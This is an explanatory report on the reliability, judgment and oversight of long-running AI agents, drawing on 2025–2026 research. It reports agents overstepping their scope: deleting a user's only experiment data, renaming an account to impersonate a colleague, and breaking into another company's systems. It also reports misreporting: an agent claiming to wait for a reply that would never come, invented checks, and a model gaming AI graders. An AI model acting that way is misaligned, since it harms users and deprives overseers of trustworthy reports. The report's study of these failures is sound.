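Repeated runs of the same tasks can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a comparable two-hour task, because both require two hours of work without a failure. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. For the five frontier models in METR's older task suite, repeated success was more common than a constant or falling hazard would allow. In the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

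The test assumes several things that the data can't verify, including that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues. The result could mean that agents become more likely to fail as they go on. It could also mean that human time is a poor guide to difficulty, so that an agent can do some two-hour tasks every time and others never, which would fit the unanimous runs in METR's data. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to find out which explanation is right. For now, there is no good evidence that an agent becomes safer to leave alone the longer it runs.

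### When one mistake leads to another

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has some of the best data on individual steps. It covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

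Mistakes are therefore far from independent, but that doesn't show that one causes the next. An agent may make several mistakes in a row because it has reached a difficult part of the task. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is better evidence that one mistake causes another, because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

Clustering also has an advantage, because it concentrates mistakes in fewer runs. At the software-engineering rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those mistakes were independent, only 25% of 28-step runs (the average length) would have none. With the measured clustering, about 43% would have none. So the simple formula can underestimate how many runs go perfectly, and it also underestimates how badly the others go.

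The formula also assumes that any mistake makes the agent fail. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents completed the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, they never acknowledged the mistake, and when nothing was visibly broken, they caught it only about one time in seven. The researchers describe these findings as directional because they rest on smaller samples. In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single mistake that started the failure.

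Agents' ability to recover from mistakes seems to depend heavily on feedback. The software agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but they still solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to poorer feedback in computer use. The tasks also differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

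Agents sometimes make mistakes that can't be undone. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Success rates can therefore overstate how well an agent would do on a real computer. The study that reported this case found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible.

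How much agents' performance drops on longer tasks also depends on the type of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 396 tasks. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on those that take two hours or more. A score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document processing task can take a person 45 to 60 minutes, but an agent needs only four to eight tool calls to do it, so errors have few chances to accumulate.

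Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, but their data support this only for some models. Their calculation treats a long task as four short ones. One version of Qwen3 succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have succeeded on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones, but it managed only 22.2%. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models in the study, achieved 84.8% against a predicted 74%. The other two leading models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, also did slightly better than predicted. The stronger models may be repairing more of their errors, or the long tasks may contain fewer than four times as many opportunities to fail.

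### An agent that waited for itself

In one run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied anything or changed its account name back.

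Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* to illustrate how errors connect. The agent went beyond the scope of its task by renaming the account. It then sent the message to the wrong person and kept believing it had reached the right one. Rereading the chat could have corrected that belief at any point in the following 81 turns.

The researchers then analysed 95 other failed runs, looking for the earliest error that contributed to each failure. The median position of this error was 18% of the way through the run, or about step nine of a 50-step run. In 42% of runs, the error was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as a search result or a check it had never performed.

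In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent acknowledged the evidence, as when one noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 31% of all the runs, an agent or tool flagged that something was wrong, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief and fell back into a slightly different version of the same loop.

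These percentages cover only failed runs. They leave out runs in which an agent noticed contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded, so the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. Claude, an AI model, did all the annotation, and people have not yet checked a subset of it. In 59% of the runs where the two could be compared, the step Claude chose as the original error was within one step of the one human annotators had called decisive.

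The runs also come from older systems. All but seven are from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, two multi-agent systems, and their collection appeared in 2025. Some of the failures weren't the agents' fault. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Newer agents may use contrary evidence more often, but Rahman and colleagues studied more recent models and also found that agents rarely catch an error unless the environment exposes it.

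### Long tasks and limited memory

One possible explanation for these failures is that a long run can exceed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. But Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in *The Horizon Gap* against equating a long task with a long context. A harness can complete a long task with a small window by summarising earlier steps, and a model with a very large window may still start each session without any information from the last.

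Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) shows that an agent running a simulated vending-machine business can lose track of it while there is still room in its context window. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text. Every model tested had runs that went off course because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. These failures had no clear relation to when the context window filled up. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their profits and losses are a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

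Letting an agent take notes doesn't necessarily help. Khanal and colleagues tested a version of their harness that let the agent save notes and see them again at every turn. On long tasks, the notes didn't raise the partial-credit score of any of the ten models, and they lowered it for several. Writing and rereading notes uses up steps and space, and if the agent saves a false belief, it keeps seeing that belief again.

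### Making a plan, following it and revising it

Planning means working out which actions will reach a goal and in what order. Traditional planning tests use small artificial worlds. In Blocksworld, for example, the model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, and a program checks whether the list works.

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan unaided. In the tests they cited, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out without errors and reached the goal. Performance fell further when the objects and actions had unfamiliar names, even though the logic of the problem was the same. This suggested that the model was relying on familiar wording. The researchers proposed that a language model should suggest plans and a separate program should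 check them.

The claim is now out of date as a general statement about models. In DeepPlanning, a newer benchmark, agents plan trips and shopping orders that must satisfy many constraints at once, using tools to look up the available options. In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) ran five models on it with a standard harness. Accuracy on shopping ranged from 10.8% for the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to 50.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On travel, which is scored differently, Opus 4.6 scored 86.0%. Models can produce working plans, but the best of the five still got about half of the shopping orders wrong.

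An agent could get the final order wrong because its plan was bad or because it failed to follow a good one. Sinha and colleagues isolated the second possibility by supplying the plan, and their models still made errors. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish such causes in more realistic tasks. For their benchmark, HORIZON, they lengthen tasks in four areas (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They define a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so a purchase that needs eight actions has a length of eight even if an agent takes 50.

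In most areas, success rates fell slowly as the researchers began to lengthen the tasks, then dropped sharply. The pⁿ formula instead predicts the largest losses at the beginning. The point at which the sharp drop came varied widely. Agents on websites failed after very small extensions, while those working with operating systems and databases could handle larger ones. The published curves are for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, so the drop would probably come later for stronger models.

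The HORIZON study attributes a large share of the failures to poor planning and forgotten constraints. In one example, an agent filters a shop's listings to show only new products, then much later adds a renewed product to the cart. The instruction is still in its context window but no longer affects what it does. An AI judge assigned most of the causes. It agreed closely with one human annotator on 40 runs, but two human experts agreed less closely with each other (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the distinction between a planning error and, say, a false assumption is partly a matter of opinion.

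To revise a plan, an agent must also work out what went wrong. Zhang, Popa and colleagues propose PIVOT, a method in which the agent writes an explicit plan and compares it with what happens. When the two differ, the agent finds the earliest step that the evidence doesn't support, keeps everything before it and redoes the rest. The researchers tested PIVOT first with the agent judging its own result, and then with feedback from the benchmark on which constraints it had failed to meet, but not on how to meet them. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6. GAIA is a set of research questions that an assistant answers using the web and other tools.

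| Claude Opus 4.6 | Shopping | Travel | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 50.8% | 86.0% | 57.0% |
| PIVOT, judging its own result | 55.8% | 89.3% | 64.8% |
| PIVOT, told which constraints it missed | 98.3% | 96.2% | 71.5% |

On the shopping tasks, the agent got six more orders right out of 120 when it judged its own work, and 57 more when it was told what was wrong. It was evidently able to repair almost every order, and the main obstacle was finding the fault. The difference is smaller on GAIA because many failures there come from information the agent never found, and repeating the same searches usually returns the same results.

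This gives some support to the older proposal by Kambhampati and colleagues. Their claim that models can't produce plans has not held up well, but a separate checker still helps a great deal when a model can produce them.

### Remedies and their limits

An independent checker has the clearest measured benefit. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes in other agents' runs, then used it to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark (from 75.6% to 78.0%), and on BixBench, a set of biology analyses (from 50.1% to 53.2%).

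The choice of checker matters, and a bigger model isn't necessarily a better checker. When Gemini 3 Flash made the selection on Terminal-Bench, the success rate was 80.9%, slightly below a single attempt by Opus 4.6. None of six leading models could identify the first mistake in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. Their biases also differed. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures.

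Even a perfect checker can't find a good attempt if every attempt fails, and in METR's data agents fail some tasks every time. Choosing among attempts also requires somewhere to make them without causing harm. An agent can write five versions of a program and discard four, but it can't take back an email it has sent to a customer.

Agents can also re-check their beliefs against the environment before relying on them, for instance by reopening a page or running a test. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that this would have caught the error in 43% of their 95 runs, and that an independent judge would have caught it in 74%. They estimated these figures from the records and did not rerun the agents with the checks, so the true benefit could be much smaller. The closest available measurement is of PIVOT's self-judged version, which compares the plan with the evidence and improved Opus 4.6 by three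 to eight percentage points.

Checkpoints, which save an agent's state so that it can be restored later, seem to be of limited help. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to just before the original error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and the restored agent would probably have repeated it. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't undo what the agent has done in the outside world. The agent that renamed its account would have found the account still renamed, and a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

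All these remedies work best on verifiable tasks. The 98.3% on shopping depended on a program that had every constraint and could test each one. On a judgment task, such as planning an enjoyable holiday, the environment may give an agent no sign that its result is wrong.

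## Can agents choose their own goals and judge open-ended work?

People have chosen the problem for agents to work on in nearly every documented case. Agents have begun to contribute important ideas, most notably in mathematics, where a computer can check the result. People who assessed agents' work in areas without such a check have mostly found it inadequate, although there are signs of improvement.

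### What self-direction adds to a long task

An agent that can work for a week without help still needs something to work on. Suppose a software company tells an agent to find something worth improving. The agent could fix a bug that nobody has noticed, rewrite the documentation, or speed up a page that few customers use. It would have to estimate the value of each project before starting, and it would have no test to check whether it had chosen badly. It would also have to notice if it was making no progress, and recognise when the result was good enough to hand over.

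All of these decisions require judgment, and a simple calculation shows what weak judgment costs. Suppose an agent drafts research proposals one at a time, and a fraction g of its drafts are good. It approves a good draft with probability a and a bad one with probability b, and it stops at the first draft it approves. The chance that this draft is good is

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

The figures below are illustrative.

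| Agent | Good drafts (g) | Approves a good draft (a) | Approves a bad draft (b) | Average drafts before stopping | Chance the result is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judgment | 5% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |
| Weak judgment, better ideas | 10% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Strict judgment | 5% | 80% | 1% | 20 | 81% |
| Perfect mechanical test | 5% | 100% | 0% | 20 | 100% |

The agent with weak judgment stops after about four drafts and hands over a bad proposal five times out of six. A larger budget wouldn't help, because the agent has already stopped. Doubling its share of good ideas helps much less than making it stricter about bad ones. An agent whose ideas are just as poor can still succeed if it has a mechanical test and can make 20 attempts.

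### Why training works better when a computer can check the answer

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For code with tests or a maths problem with a known answer, a program can score thousands of attempts cheaply. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, contrasts these tasks with choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. If it takes six months to find out whether a direction works, each score requires six months of research that someone has to pay for.

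A company could ask people, or another AI model, to score the proposals immediately. In the first row of the table, a judge like that would approve four good drafts and 19 bad ones out of every 100. Training could still work, because a good draft is four times as likely to earn a reward as a bad one. If the judge's errors are random, they mostly make learning slower and more expensive. Systematic errors are more harmful. If the judge tends to approve confident writing, for example, the model will learn to write confidently whether or not its proposals are good.

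Recent progress fits this account. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that all the major general-purpose models were by then trained with reinforcement learning to reason better, and that the gains were most striking where answers are easy to verify. The gains came largely without bigger training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

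Epoch AI's results also suggest that being easy to check isn't enough for a task to see faster progress. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setup. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for the test, so it could have missed a change. Still, if progress depends this much on what companies train for, models' weak judgment could be partly due to companies not having put enough effort into training it so far.

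In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes a model whose training has favoured the score over the purpose. He says GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and says it often expands a task beyond what the user intended. This is one experienced user's impression and he offers no measurements, though he says most of the feedback he has seen agrees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also acknowledged at the release that the company had more to do to make the models nice to work with.

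### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that rely on judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

The task is a good test of self-direction because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. An evaluation can have clear instructions and working code and still be useless, perhaps because models can pass it by a trick or because the result wouldn't change anyone's mind. METR's staff are well placed to judge because they design evaluations and would be the ones to use them. But they are a small group with their own views on what a good evaluation looks like, and another organisation might have found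 something it could use.

Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, in METR's words, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Both can be true if METR's bar is lower than usefulness, for instance if it marks a competent draft that METR still wouldn't run. In that case, the models would have improved, but not enough to save METR any work. It would be wrong to read "borderline above the bar" as "borderline useful", because the reported description of the grade doesn't mention usefulness.

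Models probably have to reach a certain level of skill at designing evaluations before they are of any practical use. A program that handles 80% of cases may be worth having, but a researcher who already has a dozen good ideas for evaluations gains nothing when a model suggests a mediocre one. Models could therefore improve at this work for years with no visible effect, then become useful fairly quickly.

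In METR's other reported judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. The task probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments, which METR (2026) lists among the five tasks on which it tested Opus 5.5 before the model's September release. Another of the five was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set target as quickly as possible.

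Given a dataset of arguments rated by people, a computer can score a model's judgments by comparing its ratings with theirs. Companies could in principle also train models on such data. A model trained this way would learn to agree with the raters, which would be valuable if they were careful and well informed. But it would also inherit their blind spots, and in philosophy informed people often disagree about whether an argument is good.

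Newsroom America reports that computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR can compare pass-or-fail results on software tasks across years, but the grade for an evaluation design depends on the grader, and graders may raise their standards as they see better work.

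### Who has the ideas in AI research?

Research is a useful test of self-direction because it includes both engineering that is easy to check and choices that nobody can check for months. Kirgis and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

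The agents started with worthwhile questions that people had already found, an advantage a self-directed researcher wouldn't have. They failed later, when deciding which experiments would answer the question and whether the answer was convincing. The original authors knew the subject better than almost anyone, but they had already reached their own answers and may have been hard to persuade of different ones. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and stronger models have since replaced the ones used.

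For its November 2026 report, OpenAI asked researchers where the ideas for its models came from. Infobae describes the interviews. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text) credited people with every idea they identified as central. Models helped implement those ideas.

Two months later, some pretraining researchers working on GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. But for both models, researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, credited people with every idea they named.

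These accounts are a small and subjective sample. People remember their own contributions more easily than a collaborator's, and an idea that develops over a long conversation may not clearly belong to either side. The researchers also chose which ideas counted as central. Codex might have proposed many others that they rejected, and the interviews can't show how many of those were good. Even so, the second researcher's story is specific and believable. The researcher chose the problem and the approach, and the approach might have failed without the agent's contribution.

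Several of the researchers said agents still lack "research taste", a sense of which problems are worth pursuing and which approaches are likely to work. They complained of low-quality output that needs close review before anyone uses a lot of computing power on it. But one interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

The same researchers value agents very highly. In a survey that OpenAI describes in the report, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Infobae adds that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. These answers are about help with work that people have chosen, so they are consistent with the complaints about taste.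 A researcher who already has many good ideas may gain more from an agent that can test them than from one that suggests another.

Similarly, in August 2026 Anthropic counted Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development. Infobae explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and that none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as still far from a substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers.

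### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI models can supply deep ideas. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly one-half. If so, the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as possible.

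People chose this problem long before Claude existed. Nobody had to judge whether a proof would be worth having, because the Clay Mathematics Institute had made the problem one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, with a $1 million award, and many results in number theory already assumed a more general version of it.

According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), work began in earnest on 6 October, and the breakthrough came on 15 November, when a combination of several existing techniques succeeded. The account of who had which ideas comes from Alpöge's own four-page statement, in which he says that he set the direction of the research, while Claude proposed important ideas for combining the techniques and was far ahead of him by the end.

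Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that in 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a statement similar to the Riemann Hypothesis in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. His proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers themselves. Alpöge says he instead used a series of transformations known as theta lifts. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with determining the length of that series, which Claude proposed should be the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

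By this account, the proof is human-AI teamwork, because a person chose the problem and the initial approach, and both sides contributed to the plan. Alpöge also decided when to release the result, after asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. But Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and nobody outside the project has verified who contributed which ideas.

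The proof itself has had far more scrutiny. Alpöge published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The code was about 17.4 million lines long, in 175,187 files. A computer can confirm that such code proves the statement written in it, but people have to check that this statement is the actual Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't assume something it should prove.

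The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities ran several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. The statement matched Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, separately confirmed that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The verified results include the generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, an important family, but not every broader version.

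This was an unusually good situation for an AI model because Claude could use Lean to check whether a step was valid without any person having to understand it. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics in the proof, and he warned that his explanation of Claude's parts, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Lean could still verify the proof, whereas in most research a result that its own author can't explain would be nearly worthless.

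Mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true, and Lean can't check whether an explanation is illuminating. Alpöge said that a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he intends to write the argument properly himself. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile as saying that a correct and understood proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already released a draft explanation, and Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, as thezvi reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

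OpenAI's results are broader but harder to assess. In September it announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. This version concerns fluids subject to an outside force. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model, introducing the collection in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI cautions that the results without them could contain errors. People had posed the best-known problems in the collection, including a case of the Hodge conjecture, which, like Navier–Stokes, is a Millennium Prize problem.

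The number of manuscripts is weak evidence of mathematical judgment. A system that can prove hundreds of statements still needs to tell which of them matter, and with 722 papers to read, mathematicians have to do much of that sorting themselves. Stronger evidence would be a model posing a new question that mathematicians then chose to work on. Riemann posed such a question in 1859, though he couldn't prove his answer.

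### Agents with broad goals

A few projects have given agents a broad goal and left them running for weeks. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Staff from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, restocked the shelves.

The first version lost money. Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that the agent sometimes invented the payment address it gave customers. When staff asked for tungsten cubes, it started selling metal objects without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It also told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

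*Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) describes a much better-run business. Anthropic had switched to newer models, given the agent software for tracking customers and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting. Weekly losses became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep the first one disciplined, but this helped less, because the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents once supported a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

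Much of the shop's improvement therefore came from rules that people wrote after seeing what had gone wrong. The agent had a lot of freedom to choose products, but people had chosen the business and its aim of making a profit. Profit is a fairly clear measure of success, even if it takes a few weeks to show, so running a shop is easier to judge than most open-ended work.

The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, gives its agents goals that are harder to measure. Several models from different companies each have a computer and share a group chat, which the public can watch. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. They raised about $2,000. Viewers could message the agents, which sometimes helped and sometimes distracted them. The agents chose the charities and the campaign, but raising that much with a public audience doesn't show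 that they chose well.

A later goal, over Christmas 2025, was to perform random acts of kindness. Some of the agents sent thank-you emails to well-known programmers. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, was furious to receive one from a machine. The agents had carried out their plan competently but had failed to consider whether a stranger would want such a message, and they had no test that could have caught the mistake. In response, Sage told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

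The models in these projects are about a year old or more, so current ones might avoid many of these mistakes. In both projects, though, someone outside the system recognised and corrected a bad decision that the agents had considered good.

### A lasting gap, or a delay?

On one reading of this evidence, judgment will remain a human strength for a long time. Feedback is scarce because of the nature of the work. However capable a model is, nobody can know this week whether a research programme will prove worthwhile in three years, so training can't supply the quick, reliable scores that drove progress in coding and mathematics. By Mowshowitz's description, GPT-6.2 Astra became much better at solving problems without becoming better at understanding what people want. Naam adds that benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers, so they can make progress look more general than it is.

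The other interpretation is that models' judgment is improving along with their other abilities, but started from further behind. METR's grades for evaluation design rose within a year. Codex went from implementing other people's ideas to contributing to some of them between two releases. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by thezvi, found that Google's latest Gemini models picked out the valuable parts of an experiment's results and sometimes suggested further work she hadn't thought of. People also develop judgment from slow and scarce feedback, largely by studying what others have tried and how it turned out, and models can read far more of that record than any person can.

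The disagreement is mainly about transfer, or how far the skill a model gains on verifiable tasks carries over to other tasks. The Riemann proof shows that a model can have original ideas about which approach to try next, which is part of research taste. But Claude had a checker to rule out its bad ideas, and we don't know how many bad ideas it had. In terms of the table, the proof is consistent with better ideas, stricter judgment, or far more attempts. A fair test of transfer would remove the checker. For example, researchers could mix a model's proposals with those of experienced scientists, have assessors choose among them without knowing who wrote which, and follow the chosen projects until the results came in.

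The second reading fits the evidence somewhat better, because almost every comparison over time shows some improvement, and nobody has identified a part of judgment that models can't learn. The evidence on how fast models are improving is much weaker. Two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time like the one for software tasks, and the interviews at OpenAI cover only two months. A model could make valuable suggestions well before anyone would let it choose the goal, since a person can discard a bad suggestion in a minute but may not discover for months that an agent has been working on the wrong problem.

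## How much human oversight do agents still need?

Agents still need people who can check their important results and stop them when they do something they shouldn't. Having people approve every step works poorly, because they soon start approving without looking. Automatic monitors can do much of the routine checking, but in July 2026 a group of agents broke into another company's systems days before their developer noticed.

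An agent can cause trouble by failing at its task or by completing it in a way that nobody authorised. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its cloud-storage bill. The agent might write a script that doesn't work, or it might cut the bill by deleting the company's backups. A more capable agent will fail less often, but it won't necessarily stay within its scope more often. That depends on whether it respects limits, and a more capable agent has more ways to get around them, such as deleting backups that a weaker agent couldn't find.

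### How much freedom do users give agents?

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use draws on two sources. The first is sessions with Claude Code, which show whole tasks but come from a single coding product. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies build software on Claude. These calls come from many industries, but Anthropic could examine each one only in isolation.

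In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, and may give it harder tasks. The agent also stopped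 to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Still, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action if each carried that 0.8% risk independently. In reality, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs.

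Anthropic concludes that users give agents less freedom than the models can handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users were learning to trust abilities the models already had. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff also went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

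This evidence shows that people are giving agents more freedom, but it's weaker evidence that agents can safely be given even more. Anthropic's staff got better models during those months, which could explain both changes. Turn length is an imperfect proxy for freedom, since a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. The study covers only one provider. It also relies on classifications made by Claude, which Anthropic's researchers couldn't check against the underlying conversations because of privacy rules. Nor could the researchers see whether a customer reviewed an agent's work later. They compare the longest turns with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledge that the two figures measure different things.

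### Approving without looking

Anthropic has since dropped step-by-step approval as the default setting in Claude Code. From August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in "auto mode", and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier model checks each action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

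Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision with data showing that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users were careless. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they seem to pay more attention to some decisions than others.

An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

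A person who clicks through prompts adds almost nothing to a good automatic check. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have caught 943 commands (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%).

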